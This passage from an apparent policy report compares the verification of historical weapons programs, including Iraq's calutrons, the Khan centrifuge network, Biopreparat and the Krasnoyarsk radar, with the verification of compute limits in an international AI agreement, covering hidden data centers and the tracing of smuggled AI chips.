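Governments had designed the standard safeguards agreements to check material at known facilities, not to find undeclared sites like Tarmiya. The IAEA also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay think it would probably have turned down secret information if someone had offered it.

A state that adopts the Additional Protocol must report the other buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines and mills, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make relevant equipment, including electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can visit the reported places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, anywhere else in the country. They can also use environmental sampling, collecting dust, soil or air to look for traces of nuclear work. The IAEA describes instruments that measure the isotopes in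 particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across, which show how enriched the uranium is.

An Additional Protocol would probably have exposed Building 80. Iraq would have had to list it, and dust from inside could have contained enriched uranium. Tarmiya would have been much harder to expose. Inspectors would have had the right to go there, but they would first have needed a reason to pick it out from Iraq's other industrial sites.

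The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Baker finds that these tips appear to be irreplaceable, and that the IAEA's methods for finding secret sites are less thorough than its methods for checking declared ones. The Additional Protocol is also optional, and as of 2023, over half of the NPT members without nuclear weapons had adopted it. The IAEA doesn't report that the others have no undeclared facilities, because it lacks the means to check.

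Syria is a recent example of how long the gap can last. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor there in September 2007, and the IAEA first asked for access the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Syria obstructed the investigation and cleared the site. In August 2026, almost two years after President Bashar al-Assad fell, inspectors saw newly excavated cooling equipment there. The agency confirmed that the equipment was consistent with a nuclear reactor, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

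### Declared data centers as evidence about hidden ones

A clean inspection is evidence against a hidden site only if a country with a hidden site would be less likely to pass. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden data center. Inspections of declared data centers find no problems 99% of the time in an honest country, which sometimes makes mistakes, and 97% of the time in a cheating one. One clean inspection then lowers the verifier's estimate from 10% to 9.8%. Ten in a row lower it to 8.3% if the inspections are independent, and by less if their results are correlated.

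Inspectors can learn more from declared sites if the hidden chips came from them, because a count would show that chips were missing. A covert project might also borrow engineers, software or data from a declared one, as Iraq's covert nuclear program used people and buildings at Tuwaitha. It would therefore make sense to give inspectors the right to interview staff and enter every building on a declared campus, including those that supposedly contain no AI chips.

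*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and suggests possible equivalents for AI. One is an inventory of all the hardware in a data center, including cooling systems. This would help check a declaration but, like the accounts at Tuwaitha, would not reveal undeclared sites. A more promising tool for that purpose is a public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipping records. Krawec considers it highly feasible because researchers could build it without the consent of any government or AI company.

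### Older chips and the calutron mistake

Analysts dismissed calutrons because an efficient program would not use them. A verifier who tracks only the newest AI chips would make a similar assumption. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does about a third as many operations per second as an H100, and the V100 from 2017 does about an eighth. The 790 H100-equivalents that could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year are therefore equal to roughly 2,500 A100s or 6,300 V100s, though in practice it would take more because older chips have less memory and slower connections. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work, so a company might scrap them, but a government set on cheating may not mind the extra cost.

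Verifiers should therefore also count older chips, in H100-equivalents, and keep retired chips on the register until someone confirms their destruction. This would add to the cost. Baker's estimate that inspections for an AI agreement would cost no more than nuclear ones assumes that commodity chips don't provide a loophole.

Even older AI chips are much harder to make than calutrons. Iraq could build its calutrons from published designs, ordinary laboratory equipment and rough iron castings, but hardly any country could make even a 2017 AI chip without foreign machinery. Most countries can get older chips only from the limited stock that a few companies sold, so verifiers can search the sales records, which they could not do for Iraq's iron and vacuum pumps because nobody had comparable records. China is the main exception, because it makes its own AI chips.

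A verifier would also have less time to find hidden AI chips before they are put to use. Iraq spent years trying to get its calutrons to work, which gave the outside world more time to find them. AI chips arrive as finished products, so a hidden data center could be doing useful work within weeks of installing them.

The main lesson from Iraq applies to compute, because a country can keep its declared data centers compliant while running an undeclared one elsewhere. The calutron lesson applies in part. A country can still use older chips to break an agreement, but most countries cannot make more of them.

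## Tracing purchases through the Khan network and after

Iraq made much of its calutron equipment at home, but Iran, North Korea and Libya bought centrifuge equipment from abroad. Most countries that want AI chips also have to buy them from abroad. Sellers, shippers and banks keep records of such purchases, and a verifier can search those records for equipment that the buyer has not declared. Iran, North Korea and Libya all bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Western governments could have seen many of the network's orders in their own export records, but they did not break it up until 2003–04.

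### From URENCO's designs to foreign customers

From 1972 Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. When he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, he took centrifuge designs and knew which European firms made the parts. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan wanted one too. Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, was based on a Dutch design, and the later P-2 on a German one.

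Pakistan could not buy centrifuges openly, so Khan bought parts and machine tools through middlemen. One of them was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had started by selling air conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) reports what Tahir told the Malaysian police. The account is partly self-serving and plays down Malaysia's role, but few sources are closer to the events. It describes a loose group of traders and engineers, many of whom had supplied Khan since the 1980s. Some knew what the parts were for, but others did not, because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment equipment.

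Khan later used the same suppliers to sell to other countries, as the British defense institute RUSI explains in *AQ Khan Redux*. Iran discussed centrifuge designs with one of the middlemen in about 1984–85, according to Tahir. In 1994 or 1995 Tahir shipped Iran two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges for about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases. Libya approached Khan in 1997. It received some complete centrifuges and uranium gas by air, and ordered parts for about 10,000 more machines. North Korea was also a customer, but outsiders know much less about its purchases. "We don't even know what North Korea got," the nonproliferation expert George Perkovich told the Los Angeles Times in *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*.

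### Why export officials saw so little

A centrifuge has roughly a hundred parts, and the network had them made in different places. Dawn reports that the network chose workshops according to the part it needed, and that investigators in Libya identified about half a dozen key ones. Turkish suppliers provided electrical equipment. *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a South African company built a system to run 1,000 centrifuges, which police found only after the BBC China seizure. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, described parts that one country designed, a second made, a third shipped and a fourth assembled, all for use in a fifth. An export official in any of these countries would have seen only a small part of the project.

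Many shipments went through trading companies in Dubai, which sent the goods on. The export papers therefore named a false end user. To catch this, the exporting country would have had to check what happened to the goods after they reached Dubai.

Control lists also had gaps. They define goods by technical limits such as strength, size or precision, and the network could order material that fell below them. The international limit for aluminum tubes, for example, is a strength of 460 megapascals. The Malaysian factory used the common grades 6061 and 6082, which reach only a little over 300. That was strong enough for a centrifuge's outer casing, which does not spin. Splitting a large order into smaller ones can also avoid scrutiny, because each looks like ordinary trade unless somebody adds them up.

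Sometimes a single order raised suspicion. In 1991 Italian intelligence reported that a university in Tehran had ordered a ring magnet from an Austrian firm, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. The magnet suited the upper bearing of a URENCO-type centrifuge, so Western agencies suspected that Iran was interested in centrifuges eleven years before the world learned of its plant at Natanz. The order did not reveal where any centrifuge work was taking place.

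### The Malaysian factory and the BBC China

In 2001 Tahir brought a new order to SCOPE, a precision engineering firm near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. The order was worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time. The cover story was that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had recommended, supervised the work. Police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making.

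SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminum from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metals firm. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, includes a delivery note for one of the tubes. It was 2.3 meters long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimeters and an inner diameter of 168. An aluminum tube of that size weighs about 82 kilograms, and SCOPE made two casings from each. At 41 kilograms per casing, 300 tonnes would be enough for about 7,000 centrifuges, though some of the metal went into other parts. Anyone who knew what the tubes were for could have inferred from the metal order alone that the customer was planning a large plant.

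Even specialists had trouble recognizing the parts. Malaysia's nuclear regulator later looked at photographs of the finished components and could not confirm that they came from a centrifuge. It said they could fit many industrial or household devices.

SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which summarizes a press investigation, the CIA had penetrated the factory, and satellites tracked the last shipment to Dubai. There it moved to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. American and British intelligence told the German authorities, who helped divert the ship to Taranto, Italy. A search there on October 4, 2003 found five containers of centrifuge parts. The Malaysian police list adds up to about 25,000 parts, including 2,208 casings. There were no rotors, the spinning parts that are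 hardest to make.

The operation still missed some of Libya's purchases. Tahir said a Turkish supplier's castings and dynamo were on the same ship and went on to Libya. Business Recorder reports that another consignment of centrifuge components arrived in March 2004, four months after international inspections of Libya's program had begun. Outsiders learned of it because Libya, which had renounced its weapons program the previous December, reported it.

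### How long the agencies watched

According to The Washington Times (2004), American intelligence had Khan under electronic surveillance by 2000 and soon confirmed that he was a major figure in the trade. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands as early as 1975, and again in 1986, not to act against Khan, because it wanted to follow what he was doing.

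The agencies had good reason to wait. If police had arrested one supplier, the others would have known they were being watched, and the agencies might have lost their sources before identifying all the customers. John Wolf, the American official then responsible for nonproliferation, called the operation "a textbook case of government doing things right." Perkovich said he didn't see what anyone had gained by waiting, since Iran obtained centrifuge equipment and knowledge, and possibly a weapon design.

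This is hard to settle without knowing what an earlier arrest would have achieved. But waiting did less harm with Libya than it would with AI chips, which a buyer can use within weeks. Much of what Libya had bought was still in shipping crates when it gave up its program, an American official told Zawya (2004), and it would have needed years to assemble a working plant.

### Purchase records in Syria and Iran

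Syria bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. When the IAEA asked why, Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy centers, but the shipping documents contradicted this. Syria had also bought graphite and water pumping equipment (Institute for Science and International Security, 2009). All three have ordinary uses, and oil drillers use far more barite than reactor builders do, but together they matched the needs of a North Korean type of reactor that uses graphite to slow neutrons.

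The IAEA was right to be suspicious. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it has now established that Syria failed to report a fuel fabrication plant, a fuel store and the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But the agency asked about the purchases only after the bombing. Nobody had used the documents to find the site, though they were useful later for testing Syria's explanation.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make such records available in advance. A government that wanted to permit a sale of listed nuclear or dual-use goods to Iran had to send the UN Security Council a proposal describing the goods, the user and the purpose. A working group of the deal's members then recommended whether to approve it. If Iran bought listed goods any other way, the purchase itself broke the rules, even if the goods were for a hospital, so a verifier no longer had to prove what the buyer meant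 to do with them.

Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first several years, and the Council approved most of them. The channel saw little use after the United States left the deal in 2018, and it ended when UN sanctions returned in September 2025. It is hard to judge from this record how well the channel worked. Legal demand may have been low because banks and exporters were nervous about dealing with Iran, or Iran may have kept buying outside the channel. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required an independent estimate of Iran's imports.

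### Centrifuges and AI chips compared

| | Centrifuge equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many ordinary workshops can make most of the parts | One firm fabricates almost all advanced chips, but many companies build and resell servers |
| What the buyer gets | Parts, which take years to turn into a working plant | Finished products, usually already in servers |
| Serial numbers | Rare on individual parts | On chips and servers, and in makers' records |
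| Legal trade | Small for centrifuges, very large for the metal and pumps that go into them | Very large: 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count |

AI chips are much easier to trace by maker and serial number. Finished products are also easier to recognize, since identifying an AI server doesn't require a nuclear engineer and its buyer can't plausibly claim that it is for water treatment. But AI chips leave the verifier less time, and the legal trade is so large that an illegal purchase can be big enough to matter and still be a tiny share of sales.

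### What smuggled chips show about tracing

American export controls are a real-world test of whether a concentrated supply chain makes purchases traceable. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the chips have kept arriving. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, a range that would be much narrower if tracing already worked well.

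The best recent evidence comes from Chinese loan records. Companies in China had pledged servers as collateral, and the filings with the central bank listed the serial numbers. The New York Times checked these numbers against records on the websites of two server makers, Super Micro and Gigabyte. It identified nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained newer Blackwell chips. The United States has allowed sales of H200s to China since December 2025, but many of the filings were made before then.

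Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the find probably included around 3,200 chips. That is 0.016% of the chips in Epoch AI's count, but they could perform 10^25 FLOP about four times in a year.

Bloomberg also used serial numbers to identify a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center. Three days later, Gigabyte announced that it had traced the serial numbers to equipment it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Investigators of the Khan network had no way to trace equipment nearly as quickly. But Gigabyte did not know how the system had got from Malaysia to Shanghai. It had required its customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. As TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*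 (2026) points out, serial numbers often help only after equipment has been diverted.

This tracing also depended on a lucky find, because Gigabyte could not have looked anything up without a serial number from the chips' final location. The borrowers listed the servers because they wanted loans, and American export law gave them no reason to hide the machines from China's central bank. A government hiding chips from a treaty partner could keep such records out of public view.

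On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied that this was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia sells to computer makers, which build servers and sell them to data centers or cloud companies. Huang said the smuggling happened further along, with "our customers' customers' customer," as quoted in AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Although advanced chips come from very few firms, the largest seller apparently doesn't know where many of its chips are.

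Huang also said that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company under US investigation for diverting chips to China, would not let Nvidia's staff look at all its boxed servers. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before they are installed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

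Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. At about $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be more than 15,000 chips. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed list a Gigabyte unit among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026. One seller's blacklist is therefore of limited use unless other sellers follow it. The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, although Huang had known of a US investigation since 2024.

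Huang was defending Nvidia's compliance, so he had an obvious interest in describing the supply chain as too complicated to track. Nvidia could evidently have done more. Three days before the hearing, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software is meant to help locate chips, but it can't report from a server still in its box.

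Labels are weak evidence of location too. US prosecutors allege that an audit failed to detect that servers had already gone to China (Fortune, 2026). Inspectors would do better to switch on a sample of machines and check each chip's identity using a built-in cryptographic key. Recent Nvidia chips have such keys.

Some users never take possession of the chips they use. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even a perfect sales record would show those chips where they should be, so verifiers would also need to know who was renting them.

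An agreement could improve on all this by obliging China to help enforce American export controls, which it currently has no obligation to do. The agreement could also borrow the rule from Iran's procurement channel that any unregistered transfer is itself a violation. Makers' production figures would supply the independent estimate that verifiers lacked for Iran.

Once investigators have found an AI chip, they can trace it much more easily than a centrifuge part, because it has a serial number and very few possible makers. But they still lose track of chips between the first sale and the final user, much as export officials lost track of the Khan network's centrifuge parts in Dubai. This will continue until every reseller has to report where the chips went.

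## Telling weapons work from civilian work, as at Biopreparat

Even if a verifier traces every AI chip to a known data center, someone may still be using the chips for forbidden work. The Soviet biological weapons program posed a similar problem, because much of its work took place in laboratories and factories that the Soviet Union presented as civilian, with equipment that a vaccine maker could also have used. Outsiders who knew a site's location still had to find out what it was used for.

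### A civilian organization under military orders

After the United States gave up its biological weapons program in 1969, Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. By the time it signed the treaty, the Soviet leadership had decided to break it. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the existing program at the end of 1971. The committee wanted to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and more resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

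The expansion included a new pharmaceutical organization, Biopreparat, founded in 1973. According to *Biopreparat*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the organization had about 40 research and production facilities, and its staff split their efforts roughly evenly between new weapons and cures. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program, which also involved the ministries of defense, health and agriculture, so the FAS figure for Biopreparat may be too high. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the program, quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, puts the whole program's workforce at up to 65,000.

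*The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) lists Biopreparat's five main sites as the Vektor institute near Novosibirsk, institutes at Obolensk and Lyubuchany near Moscow, another in Leningrad, and a production base at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. On weapons work, the sites followed the directives of the Defense Ministry's 15th Main Directorate.

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and every secret activity had one. If an outsider learned of work on a dangerous virus, the legend was that the scientists were developing a vaccine. The secrecy was explained by Problem 5, a Soviet program to defend against biological attack, which the treaty allowed. A local official who became curious about a Biopreparat institute would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret. Most scientists and technicians in the weapons program did not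 know its real purpose either.

A project that ran from 1983 to 1990 shows how much weapons work and medical research had in common. It studied the bacteria that cause glanders and melioidosis, two animal diseases that people can catch. A public health institute in Volgograd supplied the bacteria and ways to grow them, and the institute at Lyubuchany made antibodies and helped study the immune response. Vaccine developers might have done all of this, so an inspector could have read every notebook at both institutes and found nothing clearly illegal. The institute at Obolensk then developed weapons strains, worked out how to dry them and began pilot production.

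### How the Sverdlovsk cover story held up

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19, which belonged to the Defense Ministry rather than Biopreparat. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. This cover story was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep had died of it that April.

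*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that rumors of an accident reached the West that October through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and rejected the meat story. The CIA then asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was not convinced, because most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unfounded.

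The timing seemed to support the meat story too. Experts thought inhaled anthrax made people ill within two to six days, but new cases had kept appearing for about six weeks. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

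He also kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team there. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the cases from a list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

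The investigators had home and work addresses for 66 patients. Of these, 60 had lived, worked or attended classes in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometers south from Compound 19. Animals had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Five patients helped to date the exposure because they lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. The first known patients fell ill on April 4.

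Earlier experiments on monkeys also explained the late cases by showing that anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease. American analysts had been right about the leak but had wrongly blamed contaminated meat for the later deaths.

The study showed where the anthrax came from, but not what Compound 19 was doing with it. Meselson and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the leak from the deaths in a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometers downwind, where about 2% of the workers died:

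1. They assumed that 8,000 inhaled spores would kill half the people exposed.
2. In the monkey experiments, each tenfold change in dose shifted the death rate by 0.7 standard deviations. A 2% death rate is about 2.05 standard deviations below 50%, so the dose would be smaller by a factor of 10^(2.05/0.7), or about 850. That leaves roughly nine spores per worker.
3. In their model of the plume, a worker there would inhale about one in every 440 million spores released. Nine spores per worker therefore implied a leak of about 4 billion, which weigh a few milligrams.

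Other assumptions about how anthrax kills gave a figure 150 times higher, or nearly a gram. Even that amount could have come from permitted defensive research. American analysts insisted that the leak must have involved pounds of anthrax. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and others from the program said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. The physical evidence had disproved the cover story, but insiders had to explain what Compound 19 was for.

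### Two defectors and the closed military laboratories

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's major institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing since 1986 whether to destroy the weapons stockpile and keep the rest of the program, which would have removed the evidence that was hardest to explain as civilian.

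In 1991 a joint American and British team toured four Biopreparat sites. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, which draws on a 1998 New Yorker article by Richard Preston, reports that the team found cleaned-up laboratories, sterilized production equipment and officials who denied everything. "These people just sat there and lied to us," a British inspector told Preston. Pasechnik had already given the visitors a good idea of what the sites were for, but they could not confirm it from the sterilized equipment.

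Alibek defected in 1992, and his account showed that American accusations had understated the program. That February, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President George Bush that the accusations were true. In May he said publicly that military work had caused the outbreak. He promised to end the program but left the officials who had run it in their jobs.

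In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its military biological sites. According to Leitenberg, Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The civilian sites did open, largely because the United States and Europe paid to convert them, and this gave foreigners enough access to be satisfied that the former weapons institutes were doing legitimate work. Three military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified to the US Congress in 2014, and he said there was no way to know what they were doing. Zilinskas reports that Russian officials had meanwhile gone back to claiming that the Soviet Union had only worked on defenses.

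After talks on a verification protocol failed in 2001, the United States proposed international investigations of suspicious outbreaks at that year's review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, with the host country in control of the area. The European Union wanted the investigations to cover suspicious facilities too. The conference broke up without agreeing on either proposal (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*).

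### Al Hakam and 39 tons of growth media

Iraq built a factory at Al Hakam to produce biological weapons and had it running before the Gulf War of January 1991. After the war, Iraq told UN inspectors that the plant made single-cell protein for animal feed. The inspectors noticed that some of the equipment they saw in Iraq could serve either purpose, but they found no proof of weapons work. FAS quotes their later finding that parts of Al Hakam's design were unnecessary for an animal-feed plant.

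Iraq also gave the plant some real civilian work. From 1991 to 1996 its staff produced *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a natural insecticide and a close relative of the anthrax bacterium. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the 2003 invasion, that this work was meant to justify keeping the equipment.

A purchase discredited the story. In late 1994 the inspectors found that an Iraqi state agency had imported 39 tons of growth media, the nutrient mix used to grow bacteria in laboratories. Iraq said hospitals needed it to diagnose diseases. But the Middle East Policy Council reports that it arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and hospitals usually buy small packs because the powder spoils once opened. The quantity was even harder to explain. A typical medium takes about 40 grams of powder per liter, and a laboratory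 dish holds about 20 milliliters, so 39 tons would fill almost 50 million dishes, more than two for every person in Iraq.

In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, and the UN had Al Hakam destroyed the following year. Some of the growth media remained in dispute. A former member of the program told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kilograms, which Iraq had declared lost, had gone into anthrax that it never declared. This is only one person's account, but that much growth media could produce a good deal of anthrax. The fermenters or the growth media alone would have proved little. The inspectors made progress by asking whether the amount Iraq had bought made sense for the stated use.

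### Distinguishability and integration

The superpowers could verify limits on missiles but not a ban on biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute this difference to two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If this is hard, verifiers need closer access. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to what they came to check, so governments are less willing to let them in.

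They rated 24 military technologies from the Industrial Revolution onward and compared the ratings with the agreements that governments reached.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: satellites were often enough | Warships and aircraft: governments relied on remote monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: governments accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and modern space systems: almost no agreements |

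Modern biotechnology only partly fits the table. Biological weapons have few military uses, but civilian biotechnology is widespread and its companies guard their secrets closely. Chemistry has a similar mix of few military uses and many civilian ones, yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention includes intrusive inspections. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was older, already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets worth stealing. So widespread civilian use makes inspections harder to negotiate but does not rule them out. AI companies are more like biotechnology companies than chemical companies, since much of their value lies in unpublished methods.

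Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the hardest category to control because its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and it is heavily integrated into both sectors. They expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. In the appendix, they give semiconductors and high-performance computers the same rating. These are only quick examples from outside the main data set, and they warn that the lack of agreements on such technologies is weak evidence, because governments had few reasons to limit them.

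AI compute does poorly on these tests of distinguishability. Allowed and forbidden work use physically identical chips and the same methods of building a cluster. Large training runs need many closely connected chips, but this is true of permitted and forbidden runs alike. A data center can also switch from serving customers to training a model in hours, whereas at least seven or eight Soviet factories had reserve capacity that could start producing biological agents within a year of an order.

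But a compute threshold doesn't require separating military from civilian work. A training run that exceeds the limit is a violation whether it produces a company's chatbot or an army's weapon. Verifiers can therefore measure an amount of compute, whereas compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention depends on purpose. This makes the task easier than Vaynman and Volpe's rating suggests, but it is still difficult because verifiers have to work out which computations belonged to which run.

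The mixing of military and civilian uses remains a serious problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that frontier compute sits "uneasily" between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster is a visible industrial site, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. A monitor inspecting it could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute and where the bottlenecks are. Daley therefore wants monitoring that reveals only whether the operator complied and lets the inspected side check what the monitor collected. He admits it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined government.

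### Why a data center needs no cover story

Biopreparat and Al Hakam both needed a false explanation for their buildings, and such explanations can conflict with the facts. Wind records contradicted the Soviet story about tainted meat, and Iraq's hospitals did not need 39 tons of growth media. A commercial data center has a true explanation, because it does computing for customers. A forbidden training run could use the same chips, electricity and cooling, so a verifier would find no suspicious purchase. Nobody would fall ill downwind, either. Fewer people would need to know about the run, which makes a defector like Pasechnik less likely.

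How much an operator can hide this way depends on the threshold. Suppose a declared data center has 10,000 H100-equivalents and secretly uses a tenth of its capacity for one training run. At 40% of peak speed, the run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten months. Comparing supplies with the stated use, which exposed Al Hakam, would probably fail here because customer demand can easily vary by more than a tenth. At a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, even a site ten times larger would need almost eight years if it diverted the same share. To finish within a year, its operator would have to divert most of the site, and the missing customer work should then be obvious.

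Verifiers could also have a record of what happened before they arrived, which the visitors to Biopreparat lacked. The 1991 team saw laboratories after a clean-up. Instruments left in a data center could keep measuring between visits, and gaps in the record would give verifiers reason to ask questions. However, the methods for checking workloads are unfinished, and this approach would work only at sites the verifier knows about.

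An agreement could make cover stories legally useless at undeclared sites. Having fermenters was not illegal, so inspectors at Al Hakam had to show what Iraq meant to do with them. With a registration rule like the one in Iran's procurement channel, applied to every large group of AI chips, inspectors would not have to prove intent, because an unregistered group would itself be a violation. A cover story could still keep inspectors from looking inside the building, but it would not excuse unregistered chips they found there.

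Inspectors will find it even harder than at Biopreparat to recognize forbidden work from a data center's buildings and equipment, because legal work needs exactly the same ones. But a compute agreement can limit the amount of computing rather than its purpose, and verifiers can measure that amount if governments let them keep instruments on site.

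## Judging a building's purpose from its design, as at Krasnoyarsk

Visitors to Biopreparat could see the laboratories but could not tell what the staff meant to do in them. The American and Soviet negotiators of the 1972 ABM Treaty had a similar problem with radars, because the same large radar can warn of a missile attack or help shoot the missiles down. They limited where such a radar could stand and which way it could face, since a satellite can photograph both.

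### The rule and its exception

The ABM Treaty banned missile defenses covering a whole country but let both sides keep early warning. Article VI, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy, allows each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". According to a treaty commentary on the Federation of American Scientists website, this rule kept early-warning radars from contributing to a defense of the interior. A radar at the edge of the country, facing outward, detects approaching warheads but loses them once they pass over it. A radar far inland that looks across its own country can follow them closer to their targets and pass the tracks to other radars, which guide the interceptors.

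The rule also gave early warning. Large radars take years to build, so an illegal one would show that a country was preparing a national defense long before the defense was ready. According to a 1988 White House staff paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, all the American agencies agreed that this warning made the ban essential to the treaty.

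An agreed statement attached to the treaty made one important exception, allowing large radars anywhere in the country if their purpose was to track objects in space. The negotiators therefore let a country escape a rule about visible features by naming a different purpose.

### The radar at Abalakovo

In July 1983, American analysts noticed a large radar under construction near Abalakovo, a small town north of Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) describes two buildings 840 meters apart, a transmitter 37 meters high and a receiver about 86 meters high. The radar was a phased array, which steers its beam electronically, so each antenna could be a fixed wall of small elements.

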